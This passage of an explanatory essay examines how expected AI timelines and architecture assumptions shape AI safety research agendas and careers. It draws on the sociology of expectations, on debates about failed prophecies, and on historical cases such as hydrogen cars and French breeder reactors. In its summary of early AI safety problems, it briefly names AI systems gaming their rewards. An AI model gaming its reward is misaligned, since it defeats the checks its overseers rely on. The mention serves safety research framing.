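# How Expected AI Futures Lock Research Agendas and Careers into Particular Paradigms

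## What it means for a research agenda to rest on an expected future

A master's student in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam planned to do a doctorate and then research AI safety, which tries to keep AI from doing harm. Recent progress in AI then led the student to put the chance of human-level AI within 15 years at about 50%. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the student asked whether to skip the four or five years of a doctorate and become an engineer instead.

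Funders and laboratories choose problems partly by what they expect a technology to become and when. They then hire people, teach students and build tools to suit. Sometimes the technology arrives late or differs from what they expected, and by then many people have built careers on the original expectation. Some change direction and others carry on. Outsiders struggle to tell whether those who carry on have good reasons or have just invested too much to leave.

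### Expectations, agendas, paradigms and lock-in

An expectation is a statement or shared belief about a future technology that people act on now. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars that has studied such beliefs since 2002, holds that new fields often rely heavily on visionary claims, and that the early hype tends to look greatly exaggerated later. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, add that expectations matter in the laboratory as well as in national policy, because scientists use them to decide what to measure and model. Some expectations are therefore hard to trace afterwards, because they can steer years of work without appearing in a grant proposal.

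A research agenda is a stated set of problems, with methods for attacking them and reasons why solving them would matter. The best-known early example in AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from 2016. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts, it gave the field five technical problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- stopping systems from gaming their rewards
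- supervising systems when human attention is scarce
- letting systems explore safely
- keeping them reliable in conditions unlike their training

When a research agenda rests on an expected future, that future is usually part of the reason for doing the research. For instance, how to supervise a machine that outperforms its supervisors is an urgent problem only if somebody is going to build such a machine.

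A paradigm is broader than an agenda and consists of the problems, methods and standards of success that a group of researchers shares. This usage goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. One paradigm can contain several agendas, so a laboratory can drop an agenda and still work within the same paradigm.

Lock-in occurs when past investment keeps people in a line of work they would not choose if they were starting afresh. Everyday usage is looser. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, for example, warns that a doctorate "locks you in" for three to seven years, but under this definition a student who would still choose the doctorate if starting afresh is only committed.

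### Assumptions about dates and assumptions about design

A timeline assumption is a belief about when a given AI capability will arrive. An architecture assumption is a belief about how people will build advanced AI, for example by training neural networks. Both are unusually easy to see in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but this strategy is designed for a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

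They say they are highly uncertain about timing but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" strategy, one that a developer could put in place quickly if necessary, so they concentrate on safety measures that fit easily into current machine-learning practice. They considered methods that might offer firmer theoretical guarantees but doubted that these would be ready in time. They still think it is worth funding slower, more speculative work such as agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what it is to be a rational agent, meant as groundwork for safe AI. The expected date therefore put that work outside a large company's main strategy but did not rule it out.

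Shah and colleagues assume that the leading systems will continue to come from what they call the current paradigm, in which developers add computation and data, use them through learning and search, and improve algorithms. (Here "paradigm" refers to how developers build AI, not how safety researchers study it.) Large language models, the obvious product of this paradigm, are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions. If advanced AI learns, somebody has to supply a signal that separates good actions from bad ones, including actions that people cannot easily judge. Shah and colleagues therefore devote much space to research on supervising systems more able than their supervisors. Safety work that starts from existing machine-learning methods is called prosaic alignment.

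Assumptions about timing and architecture are logically separate, but in practice they are often linked. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, points out that short timelines probably go together with the view that something like today's best systems will scale up to AGI. Someone who expects AGI in three years more or less has to think that it will resemble what already exists. A missed date also seems to be a reason for less confidence in the architecture assumption, because each year of delay leaves more time for a different design to appear.

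### The AI safety field

Researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should include all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy, but they find that people in the field often talk as if it dealt only with catastrophes caused by future systems. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject, uses the narrower label "AI existential safety" for efforts to prevent risks on the moral scale of human extinction. This narrower field depends most on expectations because it is mainly concerned with systems that nobody has built yet. One of its central concerns is alignment, or getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a particular entity.

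People in AI safety work in AI companies, non-profit laboratories, universities and government institutes. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post, estimates roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. The estimate relies on staff pages, LinkedIn and a good deal of intuition, and commenters suspected it missed many company researchers.

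A few donors supply most of the philanthropic money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose funds come mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the next largest funders as the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors, at about $250 million and $200 million for the year. These are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

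Governments also provide funding. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up a grant programme called the Alignment Project, which has reached £27 million and 60 awards. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

When funding is this concentrated, one organisation's view of when transformative AI will arrive can affect a large part of the field. Coefficient Giving seems aware of this. In 2025 it created a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of dates.

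Many researchers call the field "pre-paradigmatic". *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note from the agent foundations group Dovetail, explains that the word means researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although they broadly agree on which problems need a paradigm. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can test a safety method on a machine more capable than any yet built. Results from present systems help only as far as future systems resemble them, and an architecture assumption is a claim about how close that resemblance will be.

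*A newcomer’s guide to the technical AI safety field* traces some of the field's ways of thinking to the fact that its pioneers began before deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took off. A contributor to *Conversation about paradigms* doubted that people who use the label "pre-paradigmatic" share a precise meaning, and suspected that most of them had not read Kuhn. Even a field with no common paradigm can have lock-in, because groups within it can each settle into a paradigm of their own.

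### Late, early, or in another form

An expectation about a technology can fail because the technology arrives late, early, or in a form that people had not planned for.

Lateness is the hardest to establish, because forecasts are rarely single dates. Lawsen's example is a question about AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus, which at the time had a median of July 2027, meaning a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by then. The same forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050. If AGI had then arrived in 2031, the forecast would still have been respectable, but a laboratory that had staked everything on 2027 would have been wrong. A plan can reduce this risk by allowing for several possible dates. In *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours,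 uses three scenarios that range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone should bet on the shortest.

If the expected future arrives late, the harm depends on the agenda. Shah and colleagues consider what would happen if progress within current methods slowed drastically. Much of their research would become less relevant, but the danger would also recede, so they expect their approach to fail "relatively gracefully". The main loss would be the slower research that people had skipped because they thought they lacked the time.

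An early arrival leaves less room for error because it removes the time set aside for preparation. Shah and colleagues leave several problems for later, including the possibility that a system changes its goals as it forms new concepts while running. They postpone this one partly because the systems of early 2025 seemed far too weak at that kind of learning, and they ask researchers to monitor that ability so they can tell when the risk becomes more plausible. If the ability improves faster than Shah and colleagues expected, the problem will become pressing before researchers have done much work on it.

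A research agenda can fail even when its timeline is right, if AI arrives in a different form than expected. Google DeepMind's plan for preventing misuse relies on developers restricting access to dangerous abilities, so it assumes those abilities will appear in large models that a few central developers control. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities might instead arise from several components working together, each easy to copy. A criminal could then rebuild the protected component without its protections. More generally, they say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach if a new way of building AI displaced the current one.

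One event can involve more than one of these failures. When OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, its new abilities came quickly and just from making the model larger. *A newcomer’s guide to the technical AI safety field* treats this as strong evidence against the theory that language requires complex innovations in brain architecture. Anyone who had planned around that theory was wrong about both when these abilities would arrive and what design would produce them.

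### Four questions for every case

Cases from different sciences and decades are comparable only if each faces the same questions.

1. Did the people involved state the assumption beforehand? If nobody wrote it down, a historian may credit them with a belief they never held, and they themselves may misremember what they thought.
2. Did they acknowledge that it had failed? Some groups change course and never explain why. Others announce a change of mind and carry on as before.
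3. Did people and money move? Hiring, grants and publications are better evidence than mission statements, because an old project can take on a new name. A real change in what people work on or what funders pay for, following the failure of an assumption, is an adaptation.
4. How long did that take? The clock starts when the failure becomes visible, which is often a matter of dispute, and a fair reading allows for commitments such as a three-year grant or a half-finished thesis.

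Such questions also apply to funders such as Coefficient Giving, whose funding grew roughly sixfold in two years. The head of its AI grantmaking writes that rapid progress has shortened their own timelines, but doesn't give the earlier forecast. The same post gives a second reason for the growth, which is that the organisation expects many new donors and wants the field to be ready for them. The figures alone cannot show how much of the increase came from shorter timelines.

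### Why carrying on is not proof of lock-in

Suppose the answer to the third question is no: the assumption failed and nobody moved. Lock-in is one explanation among several.

The work may never have depended much on the assumption. Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if timelines are long. If that is right, a long delay would not be a reason to stop most of it. Alternatively, the disappointment may be temporary. Borup and Konrad describe how collapsed expectations can grow again, sometimes almost unchanged and sometimes in a new form. They also note that one area can go through several collapses in a row, so waiting for a recovery does not always work.

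Or the line of work may have become a worse bet but still be the best one available. Suppose a setback cuts a method's chance of solving some problem from 40% to 20%, while the best rival method has a 15% chance. A researcher who stays is doing what a newcomer would do, so there is no lock-in. If the rival's chance is instead 30%, a newcomer would choose the rival. But a veteran of the old method might need years of retraining and have only a 15% chance of success with the rival in the time left, so the veteran does better to stay with the old method's 20%. This is lock-in by the definition above, because past investment determines the choice, but the veteran has made no mistake. The harm is to the field as a whole, which may stay with the weaker method for as long as veterans outnumber newcomers.

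Shah and colleagues describe conditions under which something similar could happen in AI development. They expect the current paradigm to last because it has a head start in expertise and capital over any rival likely to emerge soon, and because its continuing progress reduces the incentive to invest in alternatives. This is a reasonable prediction. They add that no mature alternative is nearly as promising. But alternatives that attract little investment will tend to look immature whether or not they are any good, so we can't tell from their current weakness whether developers have found the best approach or have only invested the most in it.

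The choices of people who have not yet invested anything are better evidence. If new students and new funders also pick the old line of work, the case for lock-in is weaker but does not disappear, because students learn what is promising from supervisors who have spent their careers on that work, and they apply for the jobs that exist.

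## Theory: how promises about a technology become obligations

Students and funders with no stake in a field still have to judge whether it is promising, and they rely largely on what other people say and do. Scholars in the sociology of expectations try to explain how such judgements spread and why they bind people who never made them. In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael describe this approach as looking at the future rather than into it. These scholars study how people use predictions to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, and mostly leave aside whether the predictions are right.

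In the doctoral thesis *Promising technology* (1993), Harro van Lente argued that people convert promises into requirements. Suppose a chemist says that a new material could clean water cheaply. A company then tentatively adds it to its plans, and a ministry sets up a programme. A few years later, the chemist's successors have to deliver the material or explain why they can't. Van Lente looked for this pattern in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. The membrane case became the standard example after van Lente and Arie Rip published it in 1998 as *The Rise of Membrane Technology*.

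### The rise of membrane technology

A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Engineers use membranes to desalinate water and to separate gases, among other things, and specialists in one of these uses have no obvious reason to see specialists in another as colleagues. Van Lente and Rip begin their account with "membrane technology", an umbrella label that covered all of these uses. At first the label stood for little more than a hope that the techniques had a common future, but it allowed people to speak on behalf of membrane technology as a whole.

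Spokespersons then made promises on behalf of the whole field. Someone who speaks for membrane technology can promise better separation across the chemical industry, which interests many more people than an improvement to one sort of filter.

Funders listened because a ministry or research council has to show that it is backing the technologies of the future, so it needs promising fields for its portfolio. Firms listened more defensively, because other firms were paying attention. A firm could doubt the promise and still worry about being the only one without membrane expertise if the promise came true. Once it assigned a few people to follow the subject, its competitors had one more reason to do the same.

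By then the field had a shared agenda. Researchers who wanted money had to say how their projects would contribute to it, and a company that stayed away needed an excuse. These pressures held even if nobody believed the original promise very firmly, as long as each participant thought the others were acting on it.

Van Lente and Rip follow the career of Kees Smolders, a polymer chemist at the University of Twente. Smolders studied how polymer solutions separate into phases, a process manufacturers use to make many membranes. Once membrane technology had a name, such expertise could count as the groundwork of a new field, and Smolders became one of its Dutch spokesmen.

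Van Lente and Rip use the term "promise champion" for someone who takes up a field's promise, speaks for it in public and ties a career to it. Champions gain money, students and standing as the promise spreads, and lose credibility if it fails. They therefore have a strong motive to keep defending a promise after others have begun to doubt it, and they are often the people whom outsiders ask for advice.

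Borup and Konrad describe the general pattern as a cycle. A vague picture of a possible world leads to a list of specific functions that the technology must perform. The list then justifies a "protected space", such as a funded project in which researchers can pursue the promise. Repeated rounds can bring promise and achievement closer together, but don't always. Protection gives new techniques time to improve, since they often perform worse than old ones at first. But it also makes it harder to notice when a technique will never catch up.

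### Promising as a way of funding research

Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* argues that promising has become a funding regime with its own rules and routines, most visible in fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology. Such a promise needs a problem that people already take seriously and a promise-maker they find credible. In the 1980s, for instance, promoters of genetically modified crops offered them as the solution to world hunger. Conventional plant breeding was already a rival solution, so molecular biologists presented it as an old technology with little potential left.

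Promoters can add urgency by warning that a country that starts late will be shut out of the market. They can also make progress look like a law of nature. Joly's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. People produce this trend and could in principle stop, but calling it a law makes the next generation of chips look inevitable, and companies plan for it.

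Joly describes a sequence in which several options narrow to one promise, which then turns into requirements and finally comes to seem necessary. Alternatives that win no early support drop out. Joly argues that the commitment to transgenic plants in agricultural research locked out ecological farming methods that might have brought wide benefits.

The word "might" matters because Joly accepts that no one can be sure the chosen path is the most efficient. Keeping every option open also has a drawback, since some technologies fail without concentrated investment. Joly knows of no ready-made rule for when to choose.

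Joly objects more strongly to the lack of accountability afterwards. Many managers plan around the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", in which excitement about a new technology peaks, gives way to disillusionment and then recovers at a steadier pace. People who assume that every technology is bound to disappoint for a while see no need to explain a particular disappointment or hold anyone responsible for it, so they learn little from failed promises.

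Promoters also change their description of a technology to suit the audience. They tell investors and patent offices that it is radically new, then tell worried citizens that it only extends what people have always done. Joly thinks this causes distrust when each audience learns what the other was told.

### How a lead grows

None of this shows how fast a modest lead turns into dominance. Suppose one line of research holds three grants and another holds one, and funders award further grants one at a time. If each line's chance of winning the next grant equals its share of existing grants, the leader's chance is 75%.

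Now suppose that size helps in two ways. The leader submits three times as many applications, and each is three times as likely to succeed because more reviewers know the work. The leader's odds of winning the next grant are then 9 to 1, a 90% chance. In general, the chance of winning the next grant is now proportional to the square of the existing share.

The difference between 75% and 90% leads to different kinds of long-run outcome. Mathematicians call the proportional rule a Pólya urn. Under this rule the leader's expected share stays at 75%, but its actual share fluctuates for a time and then settles at a level that nobody can predict. The line that started behind has a one in eight chance of ending up with more than half of the grants. Neither line dies out. The leader's chance of winning the next ten grants in a row is 3/4 × 4/5 × ... × 12/13 = 3/13, or about 23%, and this chance shrinks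 towards zero as the run gets longer, so the weaker line is certain to win another grant eventually.

Under the squared rule, one line ends up winning every grant. The leader's chance of an unbroken run is 9/10 × 16/17 × 25/26 and so on. These factors approach 1 so quickly that the product never falls below about 68%, which is therefore the chance that the weaker line never wins another grant. The weaker line has about a 2.4% chance of overtaking the leader and eventually winning every grant itself.

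A funder can also favour the smaller line relative to its share. If it allocates each grant in proportion to the square roots of the two lines' existing shares, the leader still has an advantage at first, but their shares eventually become equal.

| The next grant follows | Leader's chance of the next grant | Leader's chance of the next ten | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| square roots of shares | 63% | 4% | both lines approach half |
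| shares | 75% | 23% | both survive, at shares nobody can predict |
| squares of shares | 90% | 74% | one line wins every later grant |

The total number of grants matters as well as the ratio. If the lines start with 30 grants and 10, the leader still has a 75% chance of winning the next grant under the proportional rule. But the weaker line's chance of ending up with more than half of the grants falls from one in eight to less than one in a thousand. Luck therefore matters most when a field is young and has few grants.

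Economists describe such processes as increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. In his classic 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Brian Arthur imagined two technologies and two kinds of customer, who arrive in random order and prefer different technologies. While the technologies have similar numbers of users, customers choose the one they prefer. Eventually, chance brings enough customers of one kind to put their favourite far ahead. From then on everyone chooses it, because even customers who prefer the other technology are better off with the more popular one. The winner may be the technology that would have served people worse in the long run.

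Joly uses Arthur's work to explain why promises can fulfil themselves, and lists four sources of increasing returns:

- other technologies that fit the leading one
- costs that fall as production grows
- improvements that come from use
- networks that become more valuable as people join

A research field has rough equivalents, such as shared instruments, trained students and reviewers who know the methods. But grant committees, unlike Arthur's customers, can see a monopoly forming and change their rule for awarding grants. The arithmetic shows how much the outcome depends on that rule, but only grant records could show which rule funders follow.

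### What people do with promises that failed

Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into humans. Their interviews in effect tested whether a failed promise makes people more careful about the next one. In the early 1990s researchers had learned to give pig tissue some of the genetic markers of the human immune system, and many thought that routine transplants were near. One leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Researchers concentrated on hyperacute rejection, an immediate and violent immune reaction. When they learned to overcome it, they found further immune barriers.

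Looking back about ten years later, the interviewees largely agreed that people had promised too much of xenotransplantation and been disappointed. They disagreed about whether the same would happen with stem cells, which were then attracting similar excitement. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation admitted underestimating the difficulties but expected stem cells to move quickly. The surgeon argued that putting a pig kidney into a person goes against basic biology and that stem cells face no such obstacle. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh predicted that stem cells would hit the "same brick walls" as xenotransplantation, since scientists in both fields needed money and so had reason to exaggerate.

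The surgeon and the researcher thus drew opposite conclusions about stem cells from the same failure. The surgeon blamed the old technology, which gave no reason to doubt the new one, but the researcher blamed the way scientists raise money, which had not changed. Brown and Michael call remembering what people once expected "retrospecting prospects", and using those memories to argue about the future "prospecting retrospects". They think such arguments affect what happens next, because sceptical memories can discourage investors and hopeful ones can attract them.

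The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough", in which the people who produce a piece of knowledge have many doubts about it, the people who merely use it have few, and outsiders committed to a rival have many. Brown and Michael find a similar pattern in their interviews but add that one scientist can be in two of these positions. A scientist who knows in the laboratory what could go wrong speaks with a user's confidence when asking for money. Their published extracts come from a handful of people, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

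An expectation built into an organisation can also outlast people's belief in it. A government regulator told Brown and Michael that the committee overseeing xenotransplantation had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because it was "about whole organs". By then, some researchers were more interested in transplanting cells into the nervous system. The old expectation could still affect whose expertise the committee drew on, even if no member believed in pig heart transplants any longer.

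Brown and Michael are less sure than van Lente and Rip that a failed promise hurts the people who made it. In commercial biotechnology, entrepreneurs profit when share prices rise early on and can move to a newer field as hopes fade, leaving investors, patients and public bodies with most of the loss. A professor whose department and reputation depend on one technology can't leave so easily. This difference may matter for lock-in, because the harder it is for promoters to leave a failing field, the more reason they have to defend it.

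### Whether groups hold harder to a failed prophecy

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance gives a stronger reason to expect persistence. It proposes that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with what they have seen or done. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue believers. The three psychologists joined the group under cover. No flood or saucer came, and by the psychologists' account the committed members believed more firmly and tried harder to win converts. In Festinger's view, they sought converts because new believers would reassure them that they had been right.

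*When Prophecy Fails* sets five conditions for this response. Believers must be deeply convinced and must have acted on their conviction in ways that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough for events to refute, and believers must recognise the refutation. They must also have support from fellow believers. A scientist who has built a laboratory around a prediction with a set date, among colleagues who did the same, might well meet all five conditions, so it is natural to apply the theory to research fields.

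The original case now looks very weak. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that the group was seeking converts well before the predicted flood date. Martin's chief followers had written to editors and planned a book of her teachings, and Martin said aliens had told her to spread the word. Festinger and Schachter themselves recorded a vigorous attempt to win over some visiting teenagers. The claimed increase in recruitment depended on leaving out much of this evidence.

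The researchers had also interfered. Members treated Riecken, whom they called "Brother Henry", as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he criticised Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, left the house and asked a leading follower for help with his doubts. The follower gave him a speech about keeping faith. Riecken went back in and said his doubts were gone, and Martin then produced the message that God had called off the flood. The book used these events as part of its evidence of how believers react.

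The group kept up its story for some days and then dissolved. The next year, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. Kelly searched the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings and found none that defended the prophecy.

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief, objects in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment. He notes that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. Kelly doesn't dispute that they kept believing in contact with aliens, but counts only belief in the specific prophecy and its reinterpretation. Martin's inner circle gave up a prediction but kept the outlook that had produced it, and scientists can similarly drop a research agenda without leaving their paradigm.

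Dissonance theory does not depend on this one case either. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, a reply to a sceptical magazine article, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones cite many other studies of how people handle conflicts between beliefs, choices and evidence. They add that nobody claimed belief always hardens after a refutation, or that any hardening lasts for ever. This is a fair defence of the general theory, but the specific claim about groups and failed predictions still has little support. Kelly reports that studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses also failed to find the predicted rise in conviction or recruitment.

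Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that scholars kept believing prophecy groups were resilient partly because of survivorship bias. Groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to study years later than groups that break up and leave few traces. Even in the published case studies, the most common outcome is that the group ends. Groups did better when they based a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they relied on one person's revelations. If research fields behave similarly, a failed forecast should do less damage where the work also rests on respected methods, but these religious cases don't show that research fields do behave this way.

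### What the theory leaves unexplained

Survivorship bias is a problem for the sociology of expectations too. Van Lente and Rip could study membrane technology because it had become a field. For every umbrella label that attracted funders and firms, there may be many that attracted no one, and an account built from successes can't show how often promises turn into obligations. Xenotransplantation and gene therapy are useful cases because they disappointed people, but their promises were also famous before that happened.

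Better membranes could also account for some of the growth that van Lente and Rip attribute to promises. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm invests because its engineers see good results or because its competitors have invested. To separate the two explanations, a historian would need to know whether firms and funders acted before the results improved, or compare techniques that had progressed equally but whose spokespersons differed greatly in skill.

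Still, the theory explains well how a field can gain momentum when most participants have only moderate faith in it, and why even a sceptic inside a firm may recommend joining in. It also partly fits the histories of nuclear power and genetics, and several writers have applied it to AGI. Predicting where momentum will appear is harder. Borup and Konrad admit that researchers do not understand well how the dynamics of expectations differ between fields.

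Theorists have had less success explaining when people give up on a promised technology. Brown and Michael point out that the usual story of early hype and later disappointment is partly circular, because observers treat high hopes as a sign that a technology is young and then use its youth to explain the hopes. People in the middle of a disappointment can't use such a story to decide whether to wait or leave.

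Joly suggests that the answer depends on how general the promise is. A specific promise, such as a gene therapy for a particular disease, can visibly fail, but a general promise that biotechnology will transform medicine can't be tested this way. Enough specific failures can still damage the general promise, though nobody has worked out how many it takes. When gene therapy disappointed people, social scientists and the US Food and Drug Administration looked more critically at what biotechnology as a whole had delivered.

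In Brown and Michael's study, kidney patients' associations had pushed hard for transplanting animal organs, then lowered their hopes as they learned about the obstacles. By the time of the interviews, the chair of a national patients' organisation said that patients thought stem cells had overtaken xenotransplantation. A promise may be easier to abandon when another is available, especially for funders, who still need something promising in their portfolios. If so, researchers in a field with no visible rival could hold on to a failing promise for a long time, and the fact that they stayed would be poor evidence that they still believed in it.

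## Historical cases: technologies whose promised arrival slipped

A hydrogen car typically has a fuel cell, which combines hydrogen with oxygen to make electricity and gives off water. Its promoters hoped it would help to end the use of fossil fuels. *Fuelling or Charging Expectations* (Bakker and van Lente, 2009) describes hydrogen and battery-electric cars as the two most visible contenders to succeed the petrol car, so anyone who lost faith in hydrogen could turn to battery-electric cars instead.

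### Hydrogen cars

In the late 1990s Daimler began talking about selling hydrogen cars in 2004, and Honda, Toyota and General Motors made similar statements. Hopes peaked in the early 2000s, but no mass market had developed by the end of 2004. There had been similar hopes before, and Frowijn, Baneke and Kramer (2025), in *Imagining a hydrogen economy*, identify three waves of high expectations for hydrogen over more than 50 years.

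Hydrogen's promoters had a practical reason to promise a lot. Few people will buy a hydrogen car without filling stations nearby, and few companies will build stations until there are cars to use them. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares fuel-cell cars with hybrids, which can use existing petrol stations, and concludes that people have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology needs new infrastructure. The 2004 date was therefore partly a way to persuade others to invest, and it may be weak evidence of what Daimler's engineers believed.

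Carmakers seldom reveal what they spend on one technology, so researchers have looked for other measures. *Dominance in the prototyping phase* catalogues 224 hydrogen car prototypes from the 1970s to 2008, recording each car's maker, year, storage system and method of using the hydrogen. Firms tried various designs at first, but most settled on a fuel cell supplied by a tank of high-pressure gas before customers had a chance to choose. Performance and regulation explain part of this convergence, but imitation was a major cause.

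Prototype counts are an ambiguous measure of research because firms build prototypes to impress competitors and outsiders as well as to learn, so the number could rise even if the amount of research did not. *Competing expectations*, an article on hydrogen storage, instead analyses the arguments in 263 articles, using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin that separates a claim from its evidence and from the assumption connecting the two. This method works well for studying how three storage technologies competed for credibility, but it is a poor way to find out how many people were working on each.

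Storage in metal hydrides, solids that absorb hydrogen, was one of the options that lost out to high-pressure tanks. *Arenas of Expectations for Hydrogen Technologies* describes how researchers kept this underdeveloped option on research agendas by raising and maintaining expectations about it. A technology's place on a research agenda therefore shows only that someone thought its promise was worth funding.

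Research shrank along with attention for some types of fuel cell but not for others. Excitement about stationary fuel cells, which supply heat and power to buildings, peaked in 2001. Forecasts then fell sharply, but development work continued much as before. People expected less of the technology but still held the broader beliefs that justified it, and the field had by then built institutions that made it easier to carry on. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, found that some organisations were more sensitive than others to the rise and fall of expectations.

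The wider hydrogen community had a harder time. Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, report that after ten years of hype its members struggled to raise research money, especially from private sources, and felt that their own earlier overpromising was to blame. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Disappointment did the most damage where people had not turned high hopes into stable institutions and long-term commitments. If so, the contracts and organisations a field set up while hopes were high can keep it working after a missed date, even if nobody has reconsidered whether the work is still worth doing.

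Disappointment can also narrow a field. Bakker (2011), in the thesis *Competing expectations*, distinguishes the people who develop a technology from the "selectors" who decide which versions to support. When general expectations are low, selectors tend to back fewer options, both because money is short and because they worry that a wide portfolio suggests that none of the options is convincing. Rivals of the leading design then lose support just when the leader has failed to arrive on time.

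Meanwhile, hopes for battery cars were rising, and *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (2019) found that the people steering fuel-cell development had to adapt. The history fits the idea that people give up on a promised technology more readily when another is available, though it is hard to say how much of the shift was due to hydrogen's failures and how much to progress in batteries.

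### A breeder reactor with a changing purpose

French nuclear engineers also faced a rival technology, but it came from within their own industry. An ordinary reactor gets most of its energy from a rare form of uranium, while a fast breeder reactor can use the common form and produce new fuel as it runs. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) traces how France pursued the breeder for four decades. In 1954, scientists from the CEA, the French atomic energy agency, returned from a study tour of the United States convinced that the breeder was the most promising nuclear technology. They argued that a growing economy would need far more electricity and that ordinary reactors would soon use up the world's uranium.

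At first, the programme went well. A 24-megawatt experimental reactor, Rapsodie, opened in 1967. A 250-megawatt demonstration reactor, Phénix, reached full power in March 1974, ahead of its British counterpart. But the next step, an industrial-scale prototype later named Superphénix, already looked so expensive in 1969 that French, Italian and West German electricity companies agreed to share the cost.

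The French government approved construction in 1976, and large protests followed. By then, civil servants and executives who cared mainly about return on investment had gained influence over breeder enthusiasts. They began expressing doubts privately in 1976, but officials kept promising abundance in public. In 1980 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said that breeders could turn French uranium into "a reserve comparable to that of Saudi Arabia".

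The two camps eventually agreed to postpone. Before Superphénix was finished, they began calling it an early prototype for a cheaper breeder that would come later. In 1994, after seven years of operation with several shutdowns, the government reclassified it as a research reactor and said breeders might still be necessary in the very long term.

Joly and Le Renard use this history to question the usual picture of hype followed by disappointment, in which a fixed promise fails. Here, people revised the promise as they learned about costs, so there was never one clear moment of failure. That makes lock-in hard to diagnose, because a supporter could say at every stage that the programme was adjusting sensibly to new information.

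The need for breeder reactors also fell. Orders for ordinary reactors largely stopped around the world, which reduced the pressure on uranium supplies, so even a breeder that worked perfectly would have solved a less urgent problem. An agenda can therefore fail even when its assumptions about timeline and architecture hold, if the problem it was meant to solve becomes less important.

This may have been lock-in. The doubts began in the year the government approved construction, when little had been spent on Superphénix itself, but two decades of work, trained staff and national prestige were already tied to breeders and may have influenced the decision. However, the oil crises of 1973 and 1979 made a secure domestic source of energy look valuable even to someone with no history in the field. A newcomer in 1976 might well have approved the reactor too.

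### Two promises about maize

In the late 1940s, French officials considered the country's agriculture backward and saw hybrid maize, which breeders make by crossing selected parent lines, as a way to modernise it. The government's plan for 1948 to 1952 was to expand the maize area from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares and raise yields from 1.5 to 2 tonnes per hectare, which would mean about 65% more maize.

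The Marshall Plan paid for imported seed. French public researchers then bred varieties for local conditions, while officials and the growers' association organised demonstrations at village shows. Some farmers worried about the quality of the grain or saw no point in producing more. But early adopters made money and their neighbours copied them. Output eventually rose far beyond what the planners had expected.

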